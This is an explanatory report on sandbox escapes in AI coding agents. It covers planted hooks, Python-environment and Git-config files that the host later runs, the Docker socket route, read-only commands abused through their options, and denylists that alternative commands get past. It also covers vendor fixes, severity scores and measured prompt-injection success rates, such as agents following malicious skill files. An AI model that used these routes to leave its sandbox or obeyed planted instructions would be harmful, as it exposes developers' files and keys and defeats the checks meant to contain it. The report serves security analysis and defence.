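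Cohen describes the mistake in the Git case as protecting a file name instead of what the name stood for. A kernel rule of this type checks whether a file's location matches a pattern, not what Git or an extension will later do with the file. If a file in a different location can serve the same function, the pattern does not match and the kernel allows changes to that file.

Hardy had rejected the same kind of repair in 1988. The compiler could have checked whether a user had given it the name of the billing file, but the folder held other sensitive files, and Tymshare would have had to change the compiler whenever it added another. Similar repairs to the operating system's own rules had also caused problems. Each new permission made some secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke programs that had a legitimate reason to open a file. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions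 for opening a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

The makers of Visual Studio Code had a similar experience. Before 2021, they added a separate permission prompt each time someone reported a dangerous feature. Dias calls this a losing battle and compares it to Whack-a-Mole. Users had to answer several slightly different prompts, none of which covered the whole project. The team gave up on separate prompts even though, at the time, every file came from a person or from a program with the user's full rights.

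Part of the difficulty is that Cursor does not control everything that belongs on its list. Microsoft decides which files its Python extension will run, and Git's developers decide where a repository may keep its settings. Any extension a developer installs may react to files that Cursor's programmers don't know about. Even a complete list would go out of date when one of these programs changed.

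A broader rule would have helped in some cases. In January 2026, six months before Pillar published, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warned that hooks often run outside the sandbox and called for tools to prevent agents from changing configuration files in any location. That rule would cover Cursor's hooks, which the guidance describes almost exactly. It would help less with the Python flaw, because the agent there replaced a program, which few people would think of as a configuration file.

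The list was still of some use because it closed the most obvious routes. Pillar's researchers showed that it was incomplete, but because they were looking specifically for gaps, their success doesn't show how many attacks it would have stopped.

### When a daemon does the work

In the Docker finding, the agent did not need to leave a file for the editor to run. Docker's daemon creates containers and connects them to the network and to folders on the host. Other programs control the daemon by sending requests through a socket, a connection point that programs on the same computer use to exchange messages. When a developer types a Docker command, it only sends a request, which the daemon carries out.

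Docker warns that only trusted users should control its daemon. The daemon normally runs as root, the account with unlimited rights on a Linux system, and can give a container unrestricted access to any of the host's folders. Anyone who can send it requests can therefore ask for a container that reads and changes the host's files. This doesn't require a bug in the daemon, since sharing folders is one of its ordinary functions.

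A sandboxed agent with access to the socket has the same power. The kernel checks the agent's request to connect to the socket, but the sandbox doesn't restrict what happens after that, because the daemon opens the files itself, under its own rights. Like Hardy's compiler, the daemon uses its authority for whoever makes the request, even an agent that could write to only one folder on its own.

On Linux, control of the Docker socket usually gives control of the whole machine. Access is somewhat narrower on a Mac, where Docker Desktop runs containers inside a virtual machine and shares the user's files with it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026), the flaw in Cursor gave the agent read and write access to the user's home folder and let it run commands on the host with the user's rights. This may be almost as useful to a thief as full control, because developers usually keep their SSH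 keys in the home folder.

*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains why the same approach worked in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. All three limited where the agent could write, but let it run programs already installed on the computer and connect to the Docker daemon once network access was on. Each maker had written its own rules, but they all governed what the agent's process could request from the kernel, not what the daemon would do in response to the agent. The weak point was the daemon, which ran alongside all three tools on the developer's computer, so the differences between their sandboxes had little effect on the result.

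Lisichkin says all three sandboxes forbid whatever they do not explicitly allow, and that the flaw therefore affects even this stricter design. For Gemini CLI, this fits poorly with Google's description of the default macOS profile, which restricts writing but allows most other operations. Lisichkin may have used one of Google's stricter profiles, but does not name one in the post. The broader argument does not depend on Gemini CLI, because a strict rule about the agent's own actions still does not restrict the daemon.

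The flaw affected only users who had Docker Desktop running and whose agent had network access. On macOS the kernel treats a connection to this kind of socket as a network operation, so the network setting affects access to Docker as well as to the internet. Cursor blocks most network access by default and Codex turns it off, so their users had to change a setting to be exposed. A developer who did so to download packages might not have expected the change to affect a daemon on the same computer. OpenAI says Codex's current rules block such sockets unless the user specifically allows one.

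For Cursor, the two published accounts give slightly different conditions. Lisichkin mentions the network setting, while NVD omits it but adds that the user must have installed another command-line tool for working with containers. Lisichkin also writes that Docker Desktop is on basically every Mac that runs one of these agents, but gives no figure, and a developer who writes only iPhone apps may have no use for Docker.

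The danger was well known. By October 2025 Anthropic was warning people who used its sandbox that allowing access to Docker's socket "would effectively grant access to the host system". Docker's *Advanced configurations* warns that an agent with access to the socket could escape its sandbox, and advises users to allow access only if they fully trust the code the agent is working with.

Some designers left the socket open anyway because agents often need it. *AI-Jail* (akitaonrails, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that automatically gave agents access to Docker's socket if it found one, so they could, for example, start a test database. The documentation described this choice as a concession to usability. On 25 July, five days after Pillar published, a user reported that access to the socket gave the agent root access to the host. The sandbox's other layers of protection, including Landlock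 and seccomp, did not apply to what the Docker daemon did. The developer turned socket access off by default the same day and wrote that, although the danger had been clear in the abstract, having it on by default was a vulnerability.

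## Why do lists of forbidden actions and safe commands fail?

In two of Pillar's findings, the weak point was a list of what the agent could or could not do. Antigravity's macOS sandbox relied on a denylist, and Codex on an allowlist of commands presumed safe.

A denylist is safe only if whoever wrote it foresaw every dangerous operation the system offers. That requires knowing the whole system, including rarely used features, and keeping up as it changes. If a new version of macOS adds a service, a denylist permits it until somebody adds a rule, whereas an allowlist blocks it by default.

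Omissions from a denylist are also harder to notice than omissions from an allowlist. Users complain when a harmless command fails because it was left off the allowlist, but when a dangerous action is missing from the denylist, everything keeps working, and nobody may notice until a researcher or an attacker finds the gap.

An allowlist has these advantages only if its entries are narrow. Approving a command by name permits every use of it, including options that the people who wrote the list never considered, much as a denylist permits anything it doesn't name. A list of command names is therefore safe only if every use of each command is harmless, and many commands do very different things depending on their options.

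### What went wrong in Antigravity and Codex

Cohen and colleagues found that Antigravity's rules for Seatbelt, the macOS sandboxing mechanism, started from "allow by default" and didn't block some operating-system features that could run programs outside the sandbox. They describe such a profile as a list that is "always one entry short". This is a little too strong, since a denylist could in principle be complete, but the people who wrote it would have no practical way of knowing.

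Cohen and colleagues add that agents make the problem worse, because a model can retry, adapt and combine features in ways that a fixed rule does not cover. This is plausible, since a misled agent may try another way when the kernel blocks a request, while a conventional malicious program can try only what its programmer put into it. They do not measure how often agents do this.

In the Codex finding, the agent could run certain commands without the developer's approval because it treated them as read-only. One was a Git command that normally only displays information, but some of its options make it do more. Codex checked only the command's name, so it approved the command regardless of its options.

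OpenAI has since fixed this flaw. OpenAI says that when Codex is set to run only known-safe read operations without asking, it now needs approval for Git commands that are destructive or have options that redirect output or override Git's settings.

### Name, invocation and effect

Cohen and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a Git command is safe in general. Besides the command's name, a checker needs to know its options and arguments, the folder it runs in, the settings that apply and its possible side effects.

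| What the check considers | What it takes into account | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Which command the agent wants to run | Options that make the command write files or start other programs |
| Full invocation | The command with all its options and arguments | What the project's own scripts and settings make the command do |
| Actual effect | What changes when the command runs in isolation | Effects that appear later or only under other conditions |

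Checking the full command, including its arguments, would have caught the Codex flaw, but the check has to be right for every command it covers. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that the command checkers of all eight coding agents it tested still approved some supposedly read-only commands whose arguments made them write files or start other programs.

A checker that sees only the command cannot always tell whether it is safe, even if it parses the command perfectly. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes the same command in two projects. In one, the command deletes only files that the next build will recreate. In the other, it deletes the source code and the project's history, because the project's build instructions define "clean" differently.

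Wu and colleagues built Caper, which judges a command by its effects. It saves a snapshot of an isolated container, runs the command there, and gives a language model a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which network connections it attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

They tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, so only the tool's code differed. The table shows the results for the same agent under different checks.

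| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Model that reads the whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Model that also sees predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Model that also sees observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fixed rules made almost no difference here, because nothing in the command's text looked dangerous. A model reading the conversation prevented much of the harm, but largely by blocking commands indiscriminately, including most of the harmless counterparts. The model could distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones only when it was given their observed effects.

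These tasks favour Caper, since Wu and colleagues designed them so that the text would contain no sign of harm. On a broader set of 682 tasks, 19.7% ended in harm without any check. Five checkers that read text lowered that rate only modestly, to between 14.8% and 18.8%, while Caper lowered it to 6.7%.

Observing effects also has limits. A tool may behave differently the next time it runs, and an attacker could write one that detects the trial run or waits until it is over. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapted to Caper in this way. In Pillar's configuration findings, the immediate effect was only a new or changed file in the workspace. Recognizing the danger would also require knowing which program on the host was going to act on that file.

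### How often do denylists have gaps?

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, provide much broader evidence than Pillar's single case, but only about denylists of commands an agent must never run. They collected 1,709 of these lists, containing 13,332 rules, from projects on GitHub. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode (an open-source agent) and 136 for Codex.

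To judge whether a list works, Chen and Lin had to decide what it was meant to prevent. They considered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. If a list blocks at least one command that performs an operation, they assume the list was meant to prevent that operation. They call the list fragile if another command on the same machine can perform that operation without matching any rule. For example, a list that forbids the usual command for deleting a file is fragile if another installed program can delete the file.

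Their system, ShellSieve, searches for such commands automatically. A language model reads the documentation for each command on a standard Linux installation and suggests how the command might perform one of the seven operations. ShellSieve then runs the suggestion in a sandbox on a specially prepared file and checks whether the file was read, deleted or changed. If the attempt fails, the model can use the error to revise its suggestion, up to five times. Finally, ShellSieve compares only the commands that worked with each list, so a method the model made up cannot count as a gap. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so an attacker could afford a similar search.

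For each of the seven file operations, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it were fragile. If 500 lists blocked some way of deleting a file and 400 of them missed another, the figure for deletion would be 80%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, attributes the range to different classes of bypass, but in the original paper the figures vary by file operation.

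Lists from popular projects had the same problem. Those from projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars had the lowest rate for four of the seven operations, but no group of projects had a rate below 44.4% for any operation. The comparison is weak because only 11 lists came from these popular projects. Chen and Lin also found a gap in a list that Anthropic maintains for Claude Code's auto mode, and reported it to the company.

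Chen and Lin apply a demanding standard, under which a list that misses one command is as "fragile" as one that misses two hundred. This makes sense for the attacker they have in mind, who knows the list and can determine which commands the agent proposes. The first assumption is realistic because many projects publish their lists with their source code. An incomplete list may still be quite useful against an agent that makes a mistake, because the agent will probably use the most common command, which is the one most likely to be on the list. Some list authors may have wanted only this protection against accidents, in which case Chen and Lin overstate their goal.

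A command that gets past the denylist does not always run, because the agent usually asks the user about any command that is not on the allowlist either. Chen and Lin doubt that this helps much, because Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of such requests. But most requests are presumably harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them, and the figure does not show how often users approve a dangerous one. Antigravity's Turbo mode runs everything that is not on the denylist without asking.

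### Why the gaps are hard to fill

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps. For most of the operations, less popular commands were more likely to get past the lists, which suggests that the list writers did not know about them or did not think of them. Commands that can perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. Chen and Lin take this as evidence that list writers deliberately leave out versatile commands because developers need them for other work. The difference may also arise because a command that can perform more operations has more chances to get past a list.

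They reject a third explanation, that the missed commands have abilities nobody would guess from their ordinary purpose. Of the commands whose short documentation mentions an operation, 40.1% got past a list, compared with 5.7% of the others. But the second group includes many commands that cannot perform the operation, so its rate was bound to be low. The comparison still shows that many of the missed commands were easy to find in the documentation.

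An incomplete list would need an average of 217 more commands to prevent an agent from reading a file, 98 to prevent it from creating one, and 54 to prevent it from deleting one. Preventing changes to a file's permissions would take an average of only three, so a complete list is feasible where a system offers few ways to do something. The longer lists would also get in developers' way, because their agents need many of the programs that can read a file.

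These numbers do not apply to Antigravity's sandbox, because Chen and Lin studied lists of commands, while Antigravity's denylist specified which operations the kernel should block. Every program that deletes a file must do so through the kernel, so one kernel rule can block them all. A denylist at this level needs far fewer entries, and the people writing it must account for unusual operating system features instead of unusual programs. It is still unknown how often such denylists have gaps.

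### The case for permissive rules

Developers have good reasons to dislike strict rules. Haugland warned that a naive sandbox would block ordinary build and test steps, and he describes designing a usable one as a series of compromises between security and usability.

*Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a post on Google's forum, reports that Antigravity's sandbox blocked files that Git was set to ignore. Developers routinely have Git ignore their Python environments and downloaded packages, so the agent could not run the project's own tools. The user worked around the block by hiding the ignore list from the sandbox.

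A strict sandbox can have the same weakness as a list of safe commands if it must exempt some commands by name. According to *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), a project with a protected source file can be built only if the compiler may read that file. The sandbox can allow this only by exempting the build commands by name, and the exemption then covers anything else those commands can do with the file. Together, the sandbox and the agent's permission rules left five of fifteen routes to a protected file's contents uncovered. In all five, the agent got a program to run under a name the rules already permitted.

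Li tested how a strict new command checker affects agents' work. The checker examines options and refers anything it cannot interpret to the developer. Ten models completed 93 of 100 harmless tasks without it and 74 with it. Smaller models accounted for most of the drop, while the six most capable models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks. A capable agent can often find another way to do the work when a checker refuses a command, so strict checking may reduce task completion less as models improve.

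People also respond to strict rules by removing or loosening them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustrated Codex users switch to full access, where the sandbox blocks nothing. Others write very broad exceptions. OpenAI makes Codex, and its employees are presumably better informed than most users, yet a sizable minority of those using it had allowed every command that begins with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can do almost anything its user can, this one entry removes most of the protection.

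Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent systems, which found that users routinely have to choose between unrestricted access to their files and constant requests for approval. DeepakNess, the blogger who turned off Antigravity's sandbox because of its repeated prompts, chose unrestricted access.

### Does this justify allowing by default?

The best argument for permissive rules is that a leaky sandbox protects people better than a strict one they have turned off. Suppose a permissive sandbox stops 60% of attacks and 90% of users keep it on, while a strict one stops 95% but only half of users keep it on. The permissive sandbox would then stop 54% of attacks overall and the strict one about 48%. These numbers are invented, and none of the makers has published real ones. The calculation also overstates how well the permissive sandbox would work, because attackers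 would turn to the routes it leaves open once they knew about them.

The argument could be right in principle, but it only supports permitting what developers' tools need, which is much less than everything nobody has thought to forbid. When a strict sandbox breaks a build, the sandbox's maker can see which permission is missing and add it. Blocking an unusual operating-system feature doesn't break builds that never use it, so there is little to gain from leaving it open.

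Other tools on macOS show that the stricter approach is practical. Codex, for example, also uses Seatbelt but lets the agent access only what the user has explicitly allowed, according to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026). OpenAI can add selected macOS permissions to keep common tools working, instead of giving broad access to system folders.

Google's own Gemini CLI is a counterexample. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the default macOS profile "denies operations by default" but allows broad reading and network access. Elsewhere, Google has described the same profile as allowing most operations except writing outside the project, so either the profile has changed or one of the descriptions is imprecise. If the stricter description is accurate, the profile combines denial by default with generous permissions, which roughly satisfies the usability argument.

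OpenAI also requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, according to *Running Codex safely*. It lets the agent change known development folders as well and connect to expected sites, but requires approval for connections to unfamiliar ones. A large company with its own security team can maintain such exceptions more easily than a single developer can. The broad Python rules that Trębacz and colleagues found at OpenAI show that a strict default gives little protection if users can add exceptions as broad as they like.

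Antigravity's permissive default is particularly hard to defend as a way to make the sandbox easier to use. The sandbox was off unless the user switched it on, so its permissive rules did not lead to the wide use that might have made up for their gaps. The forum user and DeepakNess did switch it on, and both still had trouble with ordinary development tools. The rules were too strict about files that developers needed every day, even though they were too lax about parts of macOS that an agent had little reason to use.

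## How did the makers respond, and was "difficult to exploit" a fair judgement?

By the time Pillar published on 20 July 2026, Cursor had fixed all four flaws in its editor, and OpenAI had fixed the safe-command flaw in Codex. Google had accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them, because it considered the attacks difficult to carry out. The table combines the status that Cohen and colleagues gave for each finding with later information from public databases. The GHSA numbers identify Cursor's security advisories on GitHub. All dates are in 2026.

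| Finding | Tool | Fixed in | Advisory | CVE entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOS sandbox rules | Antigravity | No fix reported | None listed | None listed |
| Docker | Cursor | 3.0.0 (2 April) | GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc | CVE-2026-73218 (11 August) |
| Docker | Codex | Version not given; current rules block the route by default | None listed | OpenAI declined |
| Docker | Gemini CLI | No fix reported | None listed | None listed |
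| Python environment | Cursor | 3.1.2 | GHSA-p9g2-cr55-cw9c | CVE-2026-73217 (11 August) |
| Git folder | Cursor | 3.0.0 (2 April) | None listed | Pending on 20 July |
| Git command | Codex | 0.95.0 (4 February) | None listed | Pending on 20 July |
| Hook | Cursor | 3.0.0 (2 April) | GHSA-pc9j-3qc2-95wv | CVE-2026-48124 (15 June) |
| Editor task | Antigravity | No fix reported | None listed | None listed |

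### What Cursor and OpenAI fixed

Cursor 3.0 came out on 2 April, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026). Developers who installed it promptly were safe from the hook, Docker and Git-folder attacks months before Pillar described them. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* lists the Python flaw as fixed only in version 3.1.2, so anyone who stopped updating at 3.0.0 still has it.

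The public CVE entries came much later than the fixes. The entry for the hook flaw appeared ten weeks after Cursor 3.0. The entry for the Docker flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), appeared on 11 August, more than four months after the release. Lutra Security's *Cursor* (2026) gives the same date for the Python entry. A delay like this gives users time to update before attackers learn where to look. But companies often use the CVE catalogue to decide which updates are urgent. A company that had put off Cursor 3.0 in April would have found nothing there about these flaws until June.

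OpenAI took four weeks to fix the safe-command flaw. According to *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026), Pillar reported it on 7 January, and OpenAI confirmed a CVSS score of 8.6 on 29 January and fixed it on 4 February. OpenAI paid the bounty at its high-severity rate on 17 February.

Even so, the flaw had no CVE number on 21 July, according to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the software company Mend.io's vulnerability database. A company that checks its software only against the CVE catalogue would have missed the flaw, although OpenAI gave it a slightly higher severity score than Cursor's hook flaw received. Counting CVE entries is therefore a poor way to compare these tools.

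### Three answers to the Docker finding

Lisichkin sent the Docker finding to all three makers. Cursor agreed it was a flaw, rated it high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that Codex was not supposed to behave this way and paid for the report, but it classified the problem as informational and declined a CVE because the attack depended on the user's configuration. The Gemini CLI team did not consider it a bug because Google's documentation already describes the risks.

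Cohen and colleagues nevertheless list the Docker finding as fixed, without distinguishing between the tools. The advisory they cite is Cursor's, and Lisichkin mentions no change to Gemini CLI, so "fixed" clearly applies to Cursor and not to Gemini CLI. The Next Web wrote that three vendors had patched their tools. Only three companies make the four tools, so this would have to include a Google patch for Gemini CLI, which contradicts the answer Lisichkin received. A later release of Gemini CLI may have restricted Docker access for other reasons, but nothing in Pillar's account suggests that Google changed the tool in response to the finding.

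The question now affects fewer people, because Google announced in May that it was retiring Gemini CLI for consumer users (The Next Web, *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform*, 2026).

OpenAI's reasoning is more convincing for current versions of Codex, which block Docker's socket by default, than for the version Lisichkin tested, where turning on network access was enough to reach the socket.

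The attack on Cursor also required users to have turned on network access, yet the flaw got a public CVE entry. That entry records that the attack needs particular conditions, which helps keep its severity score down to 7.7. OpenAI could have published a similar entry for Codex. Because it treated the problem as informational, Codex users who had turned on network access had no CVE entry from which to learn that they had been exposed.

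### Has Google fixed the Antigravity flaws since July?

There is no public confirmation that Google has fixed the flaws Pillar found in Antigravity. The best evidence of a change concerns the editor task. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph on Google's forum, since 22 June the agent in strict mode has had to ask before accessing the folder where the editor keeps its project settings and tasks. That change came before Pillar published its findings.

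This would interrupt the attack as Pillar described it if the user had strict mode on and refused the request. The reply does not mention Pillar or describe the change as a fix for its report. The command-line version of Antigravity can also require approval for any edit to the same folder, according to settings a user lists in another forum thread, *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission*, though these may not be the defaults.

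The macOS rules are harder to judge. *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026) examined version 1.15.8, and Google had reached 2.31.0 by 9 November, so the rules may well have changed. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's announcements, covers fifteen releases between 7 October and 9 November. The headlines mention neither flaw. The summaries count 145 fixes but do not describe most of them, so they could include a fix for either flaw.

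A developer who uses Antigravity on a Mac therefore can't tell from these announcements whether the sandbox still allows anything its rules don't list. Cursor users can at least check their version number against a public entry.

### What the 8.5 measures

Of the seven flaws, only the hook flaw had a public CVE entry when Pillar published. GCVE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) gives the components of its score, which came from GitHub, which issued the entry.

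| Component | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local | The attack works through something on the developer's computer, such as a file, and not through a network connection to Cursor |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker does not have to defeat any additional defence |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack does not depend on an unusual setup |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account on the computer |
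| User interaction | Passive | The developer only has to do ordinary things, such as open a project and use the agent |
| Harm to the affected system | High | The attacker can read data, change it and stop the system from working |
| Harm to other systems | None | The score counts no damage beyond the affected system |

The score is high because an attacker needs very little to start the attack and can then do almost anything. It is below 10 partly because the attack is local, requires a user's involvement, and, in GitHub's assessment, does no harm to other systems.

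That last choice probably understates the danger, since the entry itself warns of "follow-on compromise". An attacker who copied the key to a company's servers from a developer's computer would do most of the damage on those servers.

The CVSS score also doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed, because it has no component for whether a language model will follow a hidden instruction. The "low" complexity rating applies to an attack in which the model has already followed the instruction or the hook was in the project from the start.

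The parts of the same record that address likelihood are much less alarming. On 16 June CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. EPSS, a statistical forecast of whether anyone will exploit a flaw within the next thirty days, put the probability at about 0.14% on 19 June. Only about 3% of catalogued flaws had a lower forecast. Both assessments came a month before Pillar published its demonstration. EPSS is also trained on recorded attacks, and probably few attacks on coding agents have been recorded.

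Scoring the components takes a fair amount of judgement. GitHub scored the hook flaw as a local attack but the Docker and Python flaws as network attacks, although in all three cases the attacker could plant text in a project remotely. A developer can therefore infer very little about which flaw is worse from a difference of less than one point between these scores.

### How difficult were the Antigravity attacks?

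Google placed both flaws in the category "Other valid security vulnerabilities" and then applied a downgrade because it judged them difficult to exploit. It added that an attack using the macOS flaw would need either social engineering (tricking a person) or a developer who trusts a repository containing a prompt injection. Google also praised both reports for their "exceptional quality".

These look like the terms a bounty programme uses to decide how much to pay. If so, the downgrade concerned the reward and was not a refusal to fix anything. The Next Web's summary that Google downgraded its two flaws "and moved on" goes beyond what Google's replies support.

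Lisichkin's account of the macOS flaw and *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026), which covers the editor task, show that the two attacks have different requirements.

| Condition | macOS sandbox rules | Editor task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads text written by the attacker | Yes | Yes |
| The model follows the attacker's instruction | Yes | Yes |
| Secure Mode is off | Yes | No |
| The agent may run commands without approval | Yes | Not listed |
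| The developer restarts Antigravity and reopens the project | No | Yes |

For the macOS flaw, Google has a reasonable case. Lisichkin says Secure Mode is on by default, so a developer who had never touched the settings would not have been exposed. (Google's tutorial for the command-line version lists the sandbox as off, which seems to conflict with this, but the two products may have different defaults.) To be exposed, a developer also had to let the agent run every command without asking. Lisichkin replies that people choose this setting once they get tired of approving commands. That is plausible given what Cursor found about approval fatigue, but Lisichkin gives no figure for how many Antigravity users do so. According to the AI security company Mindgard, new users choose between four modes with different levels of autonomy, and Google recommends the default, "Agent-assisted development",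 as "a good balance".

Lisichkin also says the terminal sandbox must be on, but this condition doesn't hinder an attacker, because without the sandbox the agent's command would run on the host.

"Difficult" fits the editor task less well. That attack worked with Secure Mode on, so it exposed even developers who had chosen Google's strictest protection. It also requires a restart, but developers restart their editors often, if only to install updates. The agent can also ask for a restart, which is a mild form of social engineering, and Lisichkin describes this as about the least suspicious request an editor can make.

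Google's point about trusting a repository also depends on the danger coming from the repository. Cohen and colleagues list what agents read in ordinary work, including documentation, bug reports, logs, web pages and the outside packages a project uses. Much of this comes from people other than the project's authors, or arrives after the developer has decided to trust the folder. A developer could therefore be right to trust a project, and the agent could still read an attacker's text. The attack does not require opening an unfamiliar project, although programmers routinely do so to try out other people's code.

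The remaining condition is that the model complies with the planted instruction, and here Google may have a point. Bugcrowd, which screens reports for OpenAI, could not reproduce the Codex flaw at first because the model refused the instruction, and Pillar had to send a video of a successful attempt. Fogel argues that refusal is not a security control, since a model might refuse nine times and comply on the tenth. If that were the real rate, a single attempt would usually fail. But if an attacker planted text in a popular project and a hundred developers asked their agents to read it, about ten would be compromised, which could still make the attack worth the attacker's time.

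Google has not always lowered a flaw's rating because it requires a prompt injection. Willison (2025) noted that in November 2025 Google's bounty page for Antigravity listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection of the browser agent as known issues. Google said it was working on them and would not pay for further reports. Two months later, Pillar reported a different Antigravity flaw, which also got past Secure Mode. An attacker could trigger it by having the agent read a malicious document. Google patched it within eight weeks and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. That flaw may have been more serious in other ways, but the attacker had to overcome the same first two obstacles.

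On balance, "difficult to exploit" was a fair description of the macOS flaw for anyone who kept Secure Mode on. It was a poor description of the editor task unless Google had measured how often its models followed such instructions, and Google has published no such figure.

### Does trusting a folder make the developer responsible?

Google's mention of trust is part of a wider dispute, in which some makers argue that a developer who trusts a project folder becomes responsible for what the project does.

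Anthropic has taken this position most firmly. In July 2026 the security company Wiz reported GhostApproval, a weakness in several coding tools. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had already trusted the folder, while Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their tools. In October, Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's report on the browsers built into coding tools, for similar reasons. Although Google fixed GhostApproval, it cited a developer's trust as a reason to rate another flaw lower.

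There is a sound argument for these refusals. Tyriar of the Visual Studio Code team pointed out that building or testing a project runs its code anyway. Blocking a dangerous hook that was already in the folder therefore leaves an attacker many other ways in. If a maker counted each of them as a vulnerability, it would have to count most of an editor's normal functions as vulnerabilities too.

The argument is much weaker when the agent writes the dangerous file after the developer has trusted the folder. The trust prompt is about the people who wrote the project, not a stranger whose web page the agent may read next week, and the developer can't inspect a file that doesn't exist yet. Refusing trust is often impractical too, because developers can't use the agent in an untrusted folder in Visual Studio Code. The public entry for Cursor's hook flaw covers both situations, and Cursor fixed the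 flaw without having to decide which of them was its responsibility.

GitHub implicitly took a side in this dispute when it scored the vulnerability 8.5. CVSS distinguishes passive interaction, where the user does ordinary things, from active interaction, where the user does something deliberate such as accepting a security warning. GitHub chose "passive". Someone who agreed with Anthropic could argue that accepting a trust prompt is active, which would lower the score.

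The makers also sandbox the agent inside folders the developer has already trusted, and Cursor and OpenAI do so by default. There would be little reason to do this if trusting a folder meant accepting whatever the agent might then do to the rest of the computer.

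## How likely is it that an attacker can steer the agent?

Unless a project already contains a dangerous file when the developer opens it, an outside attacker can use the seven escapes only by getting the agent to act on planted text. Google called the Antigravity flaws "difficult to exploit" largely because of this step. Several groups have measured how often it works, though mostly on other tools and under artificial conditions. The success rates they found range from well under 1% to more than 95%, depending on the model, the type of text and how hard the attacker tries.

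### Why models confuse data with instructions

A model receives the developer's request and the files it works on as a single sequence of text. Labels can mark where each part came from, but the model learns how much weight to give them only from training. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) calls prompt injection a structural weakness because models cannot perfectly distinguish instructions from data.

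A coding agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because a project's documentation explains how to build and test the software, and the developer usually wants the agent to follow it. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the developer's task, and an attacker can word a harmful step so that it seems to serve that task.

Training can improve this judgement. OpenAI has an automated attacker write injections, then trains its models to resist them while still completing the legitimate task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the new model resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in an internal test, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, to 0.21%.

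Unlike the kernel, which enforces its rules every time, a model may refuse one version of an instruction and follow another. Even at its most predictable setting, it may respond differently to the same text because of small variations in how the servers process requests.

### Malicious skill files

The highest rates come from *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a particular kind of task. Developers often download skills from public collections or copy them from other projects.

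Yang and colleagues took 471 harmful commands from a library that security teams use to test their defences. Six language models each wrote an innocent-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 malicious skill files. Each file presented its command as a step the agent had to complete before starting work.

They tried these files on Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba. The developer always asked the agent to build a simple web app, review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without stopping to ask. Both agents had automatic approval for every action, so no human could stop a command. Each run lasted at most 120 seconds.

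| Result | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Exploited, by majority vote of three AI judges | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Exploited, after correcting one known error of the judges | 96.1% | 74.0% |
| Estimate based on a human check of a sample | 95.5% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which the agent refused the command as unsafe | 17 | 95 |

Yang and colleagues counted a run as "exploited" if the agent said it would run the harmful command or confirmed that it had done so. Only one of the 5,629 runs had independent evidence that the command ran. They attribute this to the time limit and the restrictive test environment, which often cut the agent off before the command could finish. That is plausible, but the study still measured what agents said they would do, and some might not have done it.

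The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than the one for Gemini CLI. One judge alone would have put it at 94.8% and another at 22.4%. They disagreed because Qwen Code often mentioned the required step without clearly committing to it. The human check gives a range of about 66% to 76%.

The agent seldom recognised the attacks that failed. It explicitly refused on safety grounds in 1.99% of all runs. In most of the other failures, it overlooked the planted step or mentioned it without acting on it. Qwen Code also declined the step 74 times because it seemed irrelevant to a web app. Those 74 cases may explain part of the gap in attack success rates for commands that steal data, which were 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 38.5% for Qwen Code.

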